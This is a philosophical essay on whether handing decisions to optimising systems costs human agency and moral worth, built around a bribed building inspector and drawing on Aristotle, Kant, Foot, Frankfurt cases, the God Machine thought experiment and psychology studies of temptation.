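# Human agency and moral responsibility when decisions are delegated to optimising systems

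## The question and the notions it uses

Moral philosophers disagree about whether the capacity to choose well when one could choose badly is part of what makes a human life valuable. The question has practical importance when an office or a company delegates decisions to a machine. If the machine decides better than the person it replaces, fewer people come to harm, but that person no longer makes the choice. Whether this is a loss, and how large a loss, depends on theories of action, free will and moral responsibility, and partly on what people do when they can delegate a decision.

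Most of the discussion can use a single example. A developer offers a building inspector money to pass a block of flats whose walls are too weak. She could use the money, but she refuses it and fails the building. The next year the city replaces her with a system that cannot take a bribe and makes fewer mistakes than she did. The question is whether anyone has lost anything through the change.

She has lost her job, but suppose the city finds her equally good work elsewhere. Two possible losses remain. She no longer has the chance to do the right thing when it requires a sacrifice, and the residents no longer have an official they can ask why their building passed or failed. The argument against replacing her rests mainly on the first of these.

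The case idealises the system. The journalist Sequeira reports in *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* that Seattle tested a permit-checking tool and found it 87% accurate on whether applications were complete and 92% accurate on whether designs complied with the rules. Without matching figures for human reviewers, we can't tell whether the tool errs less than they do. Bribery can also move elsewhere, because a system's owners have desires even if the system has none. Albania's government has made a chatbot called Diella a minister and wants it to help evaluate public tenders, a role still in development. In a video described in El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, the avatar says it has no personal ambitions or interests. Prosecutors now accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for kickbacks,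 according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The accusations are unproven, and Diella's own development was not among the tenders in question. The inspector case deliberately excludes the owners so that we can ask whether there would be any reason to keep the inspector even if the system were better in every way the residents care about.

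### Agency, temptation and prediction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* broadly defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act. The argument depends on a narrower sense of agency, the capacity to form intentions for reasons and to act on them. The inspector takes the weak walls as a reason, forms the intention to fail the building, and fails it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) uses the word more widely. It lists seven capacities that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree, including having goals, assigning expected values to the available options, learning from outcomes and working without outside control. On that account, a robotic vacuum cleaner has a little agency. This is compatible with the argument, which is about the value of being able to weigh reasons and act on them, an ability the vacuum cleaner lacks.

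An optimising system selects the option that scores highest on an objective, which its makers gave it or which it has learned. In the usual form it works by expected value. For each option *a* it estimates the probability of every possible outcome *o*, multiplies that probability by the outcome's score *U*, and adds up the results:

EV(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

The system then takes the option with the highest total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collapse scores −1,000, a delay for repairs scores −5, and the weak walls give the building a 2% chance of collapsing if it passes. Passing the building then totals −20 and failing it totals −5, so the system fails it. *U* doesn't include the developer's money, so a larger bribe changes neither total. But the objective itself can be bad. If the city had scored a delay at −30, the same system would have passed the building.

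Temptation is a desire to do what one judges, or would on reflection judge, to be wrong or worse. "On reflection" is included to cover an inspector who takes the money while telling herself that engineers always exaggerate. A tempted person's ranking of what she thinks best conflicts with her ranking of what she most wants at that moment. The optimising system in the example has only one ranking. The system and an inspector who refuses the money both fail the building, but only the inspector has to resist a desire to pass it.

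Predictability is the degree to which an outside observer could know a choice, or its probabilities, before the person makes it. It varies with the observer. A colleague of twenty years might put the chance of the inspector refusing at 95%, while a newcomer would put it at 50%. Predictability also differs from determinism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains as the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single future. A choice could be determined and still surprise every observer, and the colleague's 95% could be a sound estimate even if determinism is false.

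### What it is to be responsible

To be morally responsible for an act is to stand in a relation to it that makes praise, blame or a demand for reasons appropriate. People also use "responsible" for duties, as when they call the inspector "responsible for the northern district", and for causes, as when they call a burst pipe "responsible" for a flood. Philosophers have written far more about blame than about praise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and some doubt that the two require the same capacities. The doubt matters here because the argument starts from an act that deserves praise. If praise requires less than blame, the inspector might earn credit for refusing even if she could never have brought herself to accept.

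In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, David Shoemaker separates three senses of moral responsibility. Imagine that the inspector had taken the money. The act is attributable to her if it reflects on her, for example by showing that she is greedy or careless of strangers. She is answerable for it if the residents can properly ask her to justify ranking the money above their safety. She is accountable for it if they may blame her or a court may punish her.

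Gary Watson, whose work lies behind the distinction, held that a terrible upbringing might reduce the blame someone deserves for an act even though the act still shows what that person values. An inspector who learned the trade in an office where everybody took bribes could be a mild example. Philosophers known as attributionists, including T. M. Scanlon, resist separating the two. On their view, if the act reflects the inspector's judgement, that is enough to hold her to account for it.

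The distinction becomes useful once a system makes the decision. When a building falls, the city can still pay compensation or dismiss a manager, so the residents may find someone to sanction but nobody who considered their building and can explain why it passed.

Philosophers usually give two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) frames these as whether the person acted freely and whether she was aware of what she was doing. The same encyclopedia's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists a causal connection to the outcome as a further condition, which other accounts treat as part of control. Philosophers disagree about what control requires. Some hold that the person must have been able to do otherwise, while others hold that she need only have guided her own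 conduct in a way that was responsive to reasons.

Under the knowledge condition, the inspector is blameworthy for passing the flats only if she was aware of passing them, of what made this wrong, of what might follow and, some philosophers add, of being able to refuse. Ignorance excuses her unless it is her own fault, as it would be if she had left the engineer's report unopened. The condition may not require strict knowledge. Gideon Rosen imagines a poisoner who buys real arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar under that name. The poisoner's belief is true but badly founded, so he does not *know* that the powder is arsenic, yet he is no less to blame. Nor would an inspector be less to blame if she believed a correct warning from an unreliable machine and passed the building anyway.

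Delegation makes both conditions harder to meet. For this reason, Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that complex computing creates a "responsibility gap", in which a harm occurs and no one meets the conditions for answering for it.

### Four degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting a system advise on, propose or make a decision that a person would otherwise have made. What the developer's money could buy depends on how much the inspector delegates.

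If the system only gives advice, it flags weak walls in the plans and she decides as before. The bribe is just as tempting, but once she has been warned, she can no longer use ignorance as an excuse.

Under a sign-off arrangement, the system drafts the decision to fail the building, and the draft takes effect when she confirms it. She can still act badly and earn the bribe, but doing so is riskier because she would have to override the draft, probably leaving a record. She can also now go wrong without a bribe, by confirming drafts without reading them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to rely too much or too little on automated systems.

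Standby intervention leaves the decision with her but adds a mechanism that acts only if she is about to pass the unsafe building, in which case it blocks the pass. When she refuses the money, the mechanism stays idle, and her refusal happens exactly as it would have without it. The structure comes from a thought experiment that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. A man called Black wants Jones to perform some action and is ready to interfere with Jones's deliberation if necessary, but Jones performs it on his own and Black never steps in. Any such mechanism has to detect the choice before it takes effect, which is one reason predictability comes into the argument.

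With full handover, the system decides. An inspector might still visit the site and take measurements, but she could not change the result, so there would no longer be any reason to bribe her.

Human involvement in a procedure does not show that a human makes the decision. In 2026 some public bodies use systems only to make proposals. Sequeira describes American cities where software checks building-permit applications and staff make the final decision, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* covers a British trial in which a model picks benefit claims for officials to review. Australia has gone further in aged care. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, human assessors there collect the information, but a tool sets the level of funding and the assessors cannot override it.

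### The argument in steps

The case against replacing the inspector, at full strength, runs as follows.

1. Human life has a value that depends on people using their capacity to act well when they could act badly.
2. A person can use that capacity only if acting badly is open to them.
3. A person can use it only if others cannot foresee the choice.
4. Handing decisions to an optimising system removes the occasions for using the capacity, or cuts the link between its use and what happens.
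5. No improvement in outcomes makes up for that.

Therefore, institutions should not replace human decision makers with optimising systems.

The idea that freedom is worth having even if people use it to do wrong goes back to theological attempts to explain why a good God permits evil. Premise 4 is newer and contains two different objections. Full handover removes the inspector's occasion to choose, since nobody offers her anything. Standby intervention leaves her the choice, but the flats will not pass whether she resists or gives in, so the outcome no longer depends counterfactually on what she chooses. Advice has neither effect, so the argument is not an objection to much of what people call delegation.

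The step from premise 4 to the conclusion also has a gap. The inspector who loses this decision can still choose whether to cheat on her taxes or lie to her sister, so she has plenty of occasions left for acting well. A defender needs a further premise, perhaps that decisions on which strangers' lives depend are a special kind of occasion, or that delegation will spread until few serious occasions remain. The latter is a prediction and needs evidence.

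Premises 1 and 4 have to stay in some form, because there is no complaint against delegation unless there is a value to lose and delegation affects it. The other three are easier to revise or drop.

The premise about foreseeability (3) can be dropped, since the conclusion follows from the other premises. A defender may be glad to drop it, because it implies that if a colleague rightly expects the inspector to be honest, the inspector's refusal is not a use of the capacity, even when no machine is involved. Without it, however, the defender loses the objection to systems that forecast what people will do and leave them to do it.

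Dropping premise 2 narrows the conclusion. Suppose the value requires only that a person act well for her own reasons, whether or not the bad option was really available. Full handover is still objectionable, because the inspector no longer acts on any reasons in the matter. Standby intervention becomes much easier to accept. The only remaining objection is that it cuts the link between her choices and outcomes, which will not matter to someone who thinks the value lies wholly in how a person chooses.

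The argument depends most on premise 5, which is also the hardest premise to believe as it stands, because of the word "no". A defender who gives it up can still hold that replacing the inspector sacrifices something of real value, which a city should weigh against the collapses it expects to prevent. On that weaker conclusion, the city might well be justified in using the system where lives are at stake, but not where little is. A defender who keeps premise 5 has to tell the residents that they must live with a higher risk of collapse for the sake of something whose value lies primarily in the inspector's life.

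## Acting well under temptation

A defender who asks the residents to accept a higher risk of collapse has to say what in the inspector's life justifies that risk. The obvious answer is her refusal of the bribe. Because she wanted the money, turning it down seems to earn her credit that a colleague with no interest in money could not earn. If so, temptation is a necessary part of what the defender wants to protect, and a world of untempted officials would lack something valuable even if none of its buildings collapsed.

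### The virtuous, the continent and the holy

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle ranks people partly by whether their desires agree with their judgement. A virtuous person judges rightly what to do, wants to do it and does it. A continent person judges and acts the same way but has to overcome a contrary desire, so Aristotle places her lower. Both rank above the incontinent person, who knows better but gives in, and the vicious person, who does wrong without a struggle because she sees nothing against it. Suppose an inspector is offered a bribe to pass an unsafe block of flats, and she fails it but still longs for the money. On Aristotle's ranking, she is decent but could be better. If desiring something involves seeing it as worth having, her longing shows that part of her still values the money above the people in the flats.

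A virtuous person can still have contrary feelings. The philosopher Roderick Long, in *Temptation and Easy Virtue*, points out that Aristotle's courageous person fears even the dangers she is right to face. Someone who runs into a burning building to rescue a stranger should be afraid, because she is giving up her safety, which is a real good. Long borrows another case from Karen Stohr, that of an officer who has to tell families that a soldier has died. The officer ought to feel some reluctance, and we would think badly of one who enjoyed the work.

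Such cases challenge the common view that virtuous people act well without inner conflict, while continent people act well despite it. In *Complex Harmony*, Schuster (2020) asks what could distinguish the two if virtuous people also feel torn when acting well means giving up something valuable. Long's examples suggest that the difference may lie in what the contrary desire is for. Safety is worth wanting even when one should give it up, but a person who forgoes a chance to torture someone loses nothing worth having.

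Kant, whom people usually set against Aristotle here, contrasts a human will with a holy will, such as God's, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A holy will necessarily wills what morality requires. It has no inclination to do otherwise, so it makes no sense to tell it what it ought to do. Human beings have needs and appetites, so for them morality takes the form of a command. In later works Kant uses "virtue" for strength in obeying that command, and he holds that we can recognise strength only by the obstacles it overcomes. A being with a holy will would have no virtue in this sense, but Kant doesn't think it would be missing anything. He treats holiness as an ideal that people should keep approaching although they can never reach it, which would make little sense if being open to temptation were an advantage.

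Two examples in the *Groundwork* nevertheless seem to favour the person who struggles. A shopkeeper charges a child the same price as everyone else because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant finds no moral worth in this. A philanthropist helps people because he enjoys making them happy, and Kant says that his help deserves praise and encouragement but also lacks moral worth. Later, grief extinguishes the man's sympathy, but he drags himself out of his apathy and helps purely because it is his duty. Kant says that only then does his act have genuine moral worth. A reader could easily conclude that helping has moral worth only when it is difficult.

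Long thinks this misreads Kant. When duty and inclination point the same way, an observer can't tell which of them moved the philanthropist. Removing the inclination shows whether the sense of duty was enough by itself, much as an experimenter removes one possible cause to see whether the effect remains. Kant requires people to act from duty, but he doesn't require them to know that they did. He also says we have a duty to cultivate pleasure in doing what is right, which would be self-defeating if that pleasure destroyed the action's moral worth.

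Richard Henson suggested in 1979 that Kant had two ideas of moral worth. One resembles a battle citation, which a soldier gets for winning a hard fight. The other resembles a fitness report, which certifies that a soldier is ready to fight, even if no battle comes. The grieving philanthropist earns a citation. An inspector whom no developer ever approaches can't earn one, but she could have an excellent fitness report.

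### Three inspectors

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) credits Foot with a central role in reviving Aristotelian virtue ethics. In "Virtues and Vices" (1978), she tried to explain why both views attract us. She describes virtues as correctives. Courage is a virtue because people in general tend to run from danger, and charity is one because they often care too little about each other. These are facts about human beings as a species, so a particular courageous person need not be inclined to run.

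Foot thinks that whether difficulty adds to someone's credit depends on where the difficulty comes from. If a man is poor, or could steal without anyone seeing, his circumstances make honesty harder, and he shows more honesty by not stealing. But if he finds it hard because he is the sort of person who wants to steal, the difficulty shows that he is not fully honest. Applying this to Kant's philanthropist, Foot argues that a person who helps gladly normally shows more charity than one who helps from duty alone, because caring about people is part of charity. Kant's example persuades us otherwise only because Kant blames the man's coldness on grief, which is a misfortune and not a fault.

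Suppose a developer approaches three inspectors with a bribe and all three fail the building. One is poor and behind on her rent. Foot's account gives her extra credit, even if she is not tempted in the strict sense. She can care a great deal about the rent and have no inclination to take a bribe to pay it, but refusing is still hard because of what she gives up.

Another person offered a bribe is well paid and greedy. She lies awake working out the odds of being caught, and in the end refuses because she knows the walls could kill someone. She has done the right thing, and it took more effort than most people ever put into refusing a bribe, but only because she cares so much about money. In a more extreme example, Long imagines having constant, overwhelming urges to kidnap and torture people and heroically resisting them every hour of the day. Someone who learned this might give him credit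 for resisting, but would hardly consider him a moral ideal.

The remaining inspector never considers the money, and our judgment of her should depend on why. If she is rich and bored by money, or too absent-minded to notice the offer, she deserves no credit for not being tempted. But she may have needed only the weakness of the walls to decide. John McDowell held that a virtuous person sees such attractions as no reason at all, rather than as reasons that are outweighed. Foot similarly observes that we say of a thoroughly honest person that stealing never entered their head.

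To tell these possibilities apart, we need to know what the inspector would do if she were poor. Long finds this idea in the *Magna Moralia*, whose attribution to Aristotle is disputed. According to that text, a temperate person also counts as continent because she could control bad appetites if she had them. Long adds that she may once have had them. We don't think less of a hurdler because years of training have made the jumps look easy, and an inspector's calm may also have taken years to develop.

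Foot's division is harder to apply to the greedy inspector if she grew up hungry, because her greed is then part of her character but was caused by her circumstances. Foot doesn't count every inner obstacle as a moral flaw. She allows that someone with a dread of heights may need courage for a climb that would take none from other people. Greed is different from a phobia because it consists in caring about the wrong things. Still, it seems unfair to give this inspector less credit than a colleague from a comfortable home who had much less to overcome.

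### Effort, sacrifice and reasons

Dana Nelkin's account allows for that sense of unfairness. In a 2016 article on degrees of praiseworthiness and blameworthiness, she argues that how much praise or blame people deserve can depend partly on how difficult it was for them to act well and how much they had to sacrifice. Difficulty and sacrifice can vary independently. The poor inspector may refuse the bribe without hesitation and lose her flat, while the greedy one struggles hard to give up money she will hardly miss. Difficulty also reduces blame, so we would judge the poor inspector less harshly if both had taken the bribe. Nelkin argues that leading theories of responsibility need to add something to explain this, because even a fine-grained measure of how well a person responds to reasons leaves out how hard it is for her to do so.

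If Nelkin is right, the greedy inspector deserves some extra praise because of what the act demanded of her. This is compatible with Foot's point, also correct, that her character is less honest than her colleagues'. Nelkin's claim is about how much praise an act deserves. An easy good act can still deserve praise, so Nelkin's account doesn't make temptation a condition of worth.

Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits explain moral worth without mentioning struggle. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Arpaly holds that a right act deserves praise if the person did it for the reasons that make it right. Markovits similarly holds, in "Acting for the Right Reasons" (2010), that an act has moral worth when the person's reasons for doing it coincide with the reasons that justify it. One of Arpaly's examples is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. Huck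 is conflicted, but he deserves praise because he responds to Jim as a person, and he would still deserve it if he had felt no conflict.

On this view, the shopkeeper's honesty has no moral worth, however hard or easy he finds it, because he charges fair prices for profit, and profit is not what makes them right. Contrary to Kant, the cheerful philanthropist's act has moral worth if he helps people because they need help, and enjoying it does not reduce that worth.

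Arpaly still thinks difficulty is relevant to praise. People can act for the right reasons with more or less concern, and hardship shows others how deep that concern is. One philanthropist would stop helping as soon as it became inconvenient, while another would continue through grief and illness. The second has deeper concern and deserves more praise, even if she never experiences grief or illness.

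Nelkin and Arpaly would disagree about two inspectors, one poor and one not, who care equally deeply about the residents. Nelkin can give the poor inspector more praise because that inspector sacrificed more, while on Arpaly's account the two deserve equal praise. The residents probably owe the poor inspector more gratitude, since she gave up more for them, but it doesn't follow that her colleague's act was morally worse.

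Persson and Savulescu (2016) favour improving people's moral motivation with drugs or other biomedical means. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, they describe weakness of will as a shortage of motivation. A weak-willed person wants to do what she thinks right, but wants something else more. Suppose the greedy inspector came to care so much more about the residents that bribes no longer interested her. On Arpaly's account, her refusals would then be worth more. If struggle were what gave them their worth, they would be worth less, which is much harder to believe.

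### How people judge the tempted

Premise 1 is appealing partly because it feels as if anyone would admire the person who struggles. The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom tested how many people do in *When the Spirit Is Willing, but the Flesh Is Weak* (2016). Their first experiment involved 65 children aged three to five and 61 adults, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Adults Value Overcoming Temptation, Kids Value Moral Purity*. Participants heard about two children who had promised to tidy up. Both kept the promise, but one found it hard because part of her wanted to break it. Asked who should get a prize for doing something good, 78% of the children chose the character who had felt no conflict, while 69% of the adults chose the one who had struggled.

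The children's answers may partly reflect how well they understood the stories. In *When it's not easy to do the right thing*, Zhao and Kushnir (2022) removed every statement that the character also wanted to do the right thing, so that she simply gave up something she wanted. Across two studies with 192 children and 193 adults, eight- and nine-year-olds now praised the character who made a sacrifice, as adults did. Six- and seven-year-olds did so only when the sacrifice was physical.

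The adults' answers depended on the kind of temptation. In *Discipline and Desire*, Berman and Small (2018) had 154 Americans compare pairs of people who both behaved well, one tempted and one not. On a scale from −4 to +4, where positive numbers favoured the tempted person, ratings averaged +0.38 for stories about skipping cake or going to the gym, and −0.86 for stories about the temptation to steal office supplies, commit adultery or refuse a sibling a kidney.

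Berman and Small then kept the act the same and changed only the desire. Michael leaves the last slice of pizza for George, who has been ill. When Michael had badly wanted the pizza, participants rated him more virtuous than when he hadn't (6.64 against 5.46 out of 9). When he had wanted to stop George from having it, the advantage disappeared (6.03 against 6.38, a difference that could be chance). Another experiment, with 217 students, added a man who used to feel tempted and had since rid himself of the desire. He turns down either a dessert while on a diet or an advance from his wife's sister. The students rated his virtue out of 9:

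| | Dessert | Wife's sister |
|---|---|---|
| Tempted, resists | 6.61 | 5.62 |
| Used to be tempted | 6.21 | 5.76 |
| Never tempted | 5.11 | 6.68 |

The students also thought the husband who had to resist was more likely to cheat in future than the one who had never felt tempted. They took his desire as evidence of what he might do next time.

Taking a bribe to pass a dangerous building is the same kind of temptation as adultery or theft, so these results count against the idea that most people would admire the tempted inspector more. *Most people do not "value the struggle"* (McManus, Padilla Fong and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence because its test was designed to favour the opposite result. One group of people invented situations in which overcoming an immoral temptation would be more virtuous than never feeling it, and 350 American adults then judged ten of these. Whether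 participants had to pick the person who was "more good" or could call the two equal, between 72% and 75% favoured the person who was never tempted. In a further study with 225 people and twenty stories, the figures were 78% when the temptation would have harmed strangers and 81% when it would have harmed friends or family. No story led most participants to favour the person who overcame temptation.

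McManus and colleagues suspect that Starmans and Bloom's stories were unusual. In one, the untempted child doesn't like playing outside with her friends, which might make her seem cold, or make her good behaviour seem like no achievement. *Temptation and Virtue* (2025) tested that explanation with 328 participants, using stories about temptations such as watching football instead of working. It found that 63% praised the struggler more when the other person disliked the tempting activity, compared with 53% when that detail was left out. So the detail explains part of the preference, but not all of it. People seem to distinguish, as we did with the third inspector, between someone who refuses money and someone who has no use for it.

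A final study in the same paper gave 310 American adults both kinds of story. For moral temptations, participants gave the untempted person about 0.45 points more praise on a seven-point scale. For non-moral temptations, the struggler received more praise only from participants who had read all the non-moral stories first, so that preference looks fragile. Both effects are small compared with the effect of the choice itself. In the paper's opening study, characters who chose badly were rated almost three points lower, while feeling conflicted before choosing well changed ratings by about a tenth of a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

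None of these experiments tests Foot's account directly by comparing a needy person with a greedy one, but two older results that McManus and colleagues describe come close. Bigman and Tamir (2016) found that people thought better of a man who had to get off his bus and run after a woman to return her wallet than of one who could simply hand it to her. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2013) found that people thought worse of someone who returned a wallet after deliberating than of someone who returned it at once. As Foot would predict, the external obstacle increased the credit people gave, while hesitation reduced it.

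Agreement among American adults can't settle what makes an act worthy. But about three-quarters of people rank the untempted person higher, so a defender of premise 1 can't claim that common sense supports the view that temptation is necessary.

### Whether good conduct depends on resisting

Field studies of self-control suggest that resisting temptation plays a smaller part in behaving well than one would expect. Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues (2012) gave 205 adults in Germany beepers for a week and collected 7,827 reports of desires, most of which involved no conflict. People who scored high on self-control as a personality trait reported less conflict between their desires and their goals, and they didn't report spending more of their time resisting. Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht (2017) followed students through a semester. Students who experienced more temptation were less likely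 to reach their goals, and the effort they put into resisting made no clear difference.

These studies measure correlations, and the desires in them were mostly for things like food, sleep and entertainment. Few participants would have had to turn down a bribe during the week they were surveyed. The students were also pursuing their own goals rather than protecting strangers. Even so, the pattern fits Aristotle's account better than the idea that good people constantly resist temptation.

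Resisting temptation still seems to matter while a habit is forming. In Big Questions Online's *Can Virtuous Habits Be Cultivated?*, the psychologist Roy Baumeister describes a recovered alcoholic who covers his glass with his hand as the waiter pours the wine. The gesture is now a habit, but forming it took willpower. If every refusal were still as hard as on his first sober day, he would probably have started drinking again long ago.

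### Which version of the premise survives

We should give up the claim that an act needs temptation to have worth. It implies that the greedy inspector's refusal is worthier than that of a colleague who thinks only of the residents, and that people lose worth by becoming better. Milton's scorn for untested virtue is easier to share if we suspect that the untested person would fail, but that doubt about her character doesn't make the test valuable in itself.

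Temptation can reveal a person's worth. When a poor inspector refuses a bribe, the city learns something about her that it might not have learned from twenty uneventful years. This version of the premise is true, but it gives little support to the argument against replacing her. The city wants to know which inspectors are honest mainly so that unsafe buildings don't pass, and a better system could prevent that without showing who is honest. Resisting temptation is also ambiguous evidence of worth because it reveals the desire as well as the resistance, and Berman and Small's participants trusted the tempted husband less.

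The claim that temptation helps form character has more in its favour. Nobody is born honest, and people who now find honesty easy may have become honest partly by refusing things they wanted. How much of this practice people need, and whether they can get enough of it outside their work, are empirical questions. An inspector could presumably learn to resist temptation when claiming expenses, where giving in would cost the city some money but would not cause a block of flats to collapse.

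Nelkin's point about sacrifice also holds, but it gives no reason to keep requiring sacrifices. Aristotle approved of private property partly because it makes generosity possible, but, as Long notes, he thought it would be wicked to seek war in order to have chances to be brave. A city that tolerated bribery so that its inspectors could keep refusing bribes would make the same mistake.

Premise 1 is most plausible if it refers to acting well for the right reasons, without mentioning temptation. The inspector who fails the building because people might die in it does something valuable whether or not she wanted the money. The objection to full handover therefore doesn't depend on whether she was tempted.

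## Whether responsibility requires being able to do otherwise

Even if the inspector's credit doesn't depend on temptation, premise 2 makes it depend on her having been able to pass the building. This condition seems obvious from how people excuse each other. If a gunman forced an inspector to pass the flats, we would not blame her, and the natural explanation is that she had no choice.

According to the principle of alternative possibilities, a person is morally responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. If this is true, an inspector whose device makes it impossible to pass unsafe buildings deserves no credit for failing them. Harry Frankfurt argued against the principle in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). He observed that philosophers with opposed theories of free will all relied on it, and that some considered it true a priori.

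### Frankfurt's counterexample

Frankfurt begins with a case in which Jones has decided, for his own reasons, to do something, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones does it. For Frankfurt, whether Jones is responsible depends on what moved him. If he panicked, forgot his earlier decision and acted from terror alone, he isn't responsible for the act, although he may be responsible for having made the decision. Frankfurt holds him fully responsible if he is a reasonable man who would have given in to the threat if necessary, but who in fact acted on his earlier decision.

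A critic can reply that Jones could still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with Black, who stands ready to intervene if needed, so that Jones cannot do otherwise.

1. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind whether to perform the act that Black wants.
2. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide on anything else, he will make Jones decide on the act and perform it. He may use a potion, hypnosis, direct manipulation of the brain, or whatever else the reader thinks would leave Jones unable to do otherwise.
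3. Jones decides on the act for his own reasons and performs it. Black does nothing.
4. Jones could not have avoided performing the act.
5. Everything happened just as it would have happened without Black, so Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black.
6. A person can therefore be responsible for an act that he could not have avoided, and the principle is false.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step, which Frankfurt defends by considering what excuses are for. When someone says "I couldn't have done anything else", we normally take this to explain why she acted. But if she would have done the same thing for the same reasons without some circumstance, that circumstance doesn't explain her act, and it seems arbitrary to count it for or against her. An inspector who happily took a bribe could hardly excuse herself by pointing out that, as she later learned,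 a gunman had been waiting outside in case she refused.

Frankfurt proposes instead that a person is not responsible for an act if she did it *only because* she could not have done otherwise. This principle still excuses the inspector who acted out of fear of the gunman. Frankfurt also notes that a machine programmed to do what Black does could take his place.

### The God Machine

Persson and Savulescu apply the example to praise. They imagine a mechanism in your brain that would have forced you to decide to do the right thing if you had been on the way to a wrong decision. You decide rightly after weighing the reasons, so the mechanism does nothing. They argue that you deserve as much praise as someone who decides in the same way without the mechanism, because praise depends on what actually led to the decision.

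An earlier article, *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012), extended the idea to the whole human race. The God Machine is an imaginary computer in 2050 that monitors everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions, and can change them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It acts only to prevent grave wrongs such as murder, torture and rape, and leaves people free to tell small lies or cheat on their partners. When someone is about to commit a murder, he "changes his mind" and credits his good moral education.

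In the 2012 story, the machine prevents only acts that would have sent the offender to prison, and the prisons have closed. Persson and Savulescu set a stricter standard for intervention in the later article. They say that interfering with people's freedom is bad in itself, so the machine should do it only to prevent something worse, and they would let it ignore petty theft and tax evasion. Neither article discusses bribery, but a bribe that leaves families living behind walls that could collapse would probably be serious enough for the machine to intervene.

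Most people never come close to murdering anyone, so the machine watches them and does nothing. They are in the same position as Jones. They cannot commit murder, but this plays no part in explaining why they don't. If Frankfurt is right, they are as responsible for their conduct as anyone is now.

The would-be murderer's position differs from Jones's because the machine fully explains why he spared his victim, so he deserves no praise for it. He resembles the Jones who panicked: we might blame him for what he had decided by himself, but he deserves no credit for his later conduct. Savulescu and Persson accept that the machine undermines the autonomy of the people it alters and does not morally improve them, but they defend it because it prevents harm. The only exception they make is for someone who connects to the machine voluntarily. Such a person is like Ulysses, who chose his own restraint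 when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and survive.

Because the machine intervenes secretly, it is hard to tell the two groups apart. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* (2020) objects that people living under the machine seem unable to give anyone, even themselves, warranted praise for not committing terrible acts. A man who has spared his enemy can't tell whether he did so out of decency or because the machine stepped in. This doesn't refute Frankfurt, since someone can deserve praise that nobody is in a position to give. This uncertainty would matter to a city that wanted to know which of its inspectors were honest, but the city could resolve it by recording every intervention.

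### The locked room

John Harris, a persistent critic of the God Machine, compares living under it to sitting in a room that someone has locked without your knowledge. Even if you are happy to stay, you are not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree that you can't leave, but they say you still stay freely, because the lock doesn't affect your deliberation. In their variation, you don't know whether the door is locked, and you could check but don't bother because you want to stay. They think it would be peculiar if whether you stayed freely depended on a fact you had freely chosen not to find out.

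The example comes from John Locke. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) uses Locke's verdict on it against them. Locke held that the man in the room stays voluntarily, because he wants to talk to the person he is with, but is not at liberty to leave. Harris adds three cases of his own. Officials cancel your passport without telling you, and you never try to travel. Seriously ill people keep a lethal dose of painkillers in case life becomes unbearable, and the machine secretly replaces the drugs with sugar pills. The machine erases your Italian while you sleep, and you never have occasion to speak it before you die. Harris thinks it absurd to say that these people have lost nothing.

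Harris is right that the people in his cases have lost something, but those cases concern freedom, and the principle of alternative possibilities concerns responsibility. Suppose the person in the locked room stays all night to comfort a sick friend. If the friend learns in the morning that the door was locked, he has no reason to be less grateful. Locke's distinction even helps Frankfurt, since it allows an act to be voluntary when the person has no alternative. Persson and Savulescu claim more than they need when they insist that the person also stays *freely*, because Premise 2 can fail even if Harris is right about the word "free". Whether it is bad to lose the freedom to do wrong is a separate question.

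A more serious difficulty is that the locked room example relies on your not knowing about the lock, which is why the lock doesn't affect your deliberation. People in the 2012 story know that the God Machine exists, and an inspector would presumably know about a device that her own office had installed. She could still be responsible, as Frankfurt's reasonable Jones is when he knows about the threat but acts for his original reasons. But knowing about the device gives her another possible reason to refuse the bribe: the pass would never take effect, and the developer would want his money back. If that is why she refuses, she is like Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because it is good for business. Once developers know about the device, they will probably stop offering bribes. The device may therefore leave her very few chances to refuse one, even though it never interferes with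 a refusal.

### Ought implies can

Harris also argues that anyone who gives up the principle of alternative possibilities must give up the more basic principle that a person ought to do something only if she can. Most people would be reluctant to abandon this. It would be unreasonable to tell someone she ought to have saved a drowning child if she was a hundred miles away.

Persson and Savulescu reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that "ought implies can" is incompatible with determinism, and so implies that determinism is false. The second is that if determinism is false, the principle of alternative possibilities is true. "Ought implies can" therefore implies the principle of alternative possibilities, so anyone who denies that principle has to deny "ought implies can" too.

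The argument is valid in this form, but Harris has little right to use its opening premise. Many philosophers are compatibilists, who think that people can be free and have obligations even if determinism is true. They can interpret "she can do it" to mean that she will do it if she decides to, which may be true in a deterministic world. Harris says that some version of compatibilism is probably right. In a note to *How Narrow the Strait!* (2014), he had already conceded that his claim begs the question between compatibilists and their opponents.

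Persson and Savulescu also give a more direct answer. It may be true that you ought to stay in the locked room, and this is consistent with "ought implies can" because you can stay. The principle requires only that you be able to do what you ought to do, not that you also be able to do the opposite.

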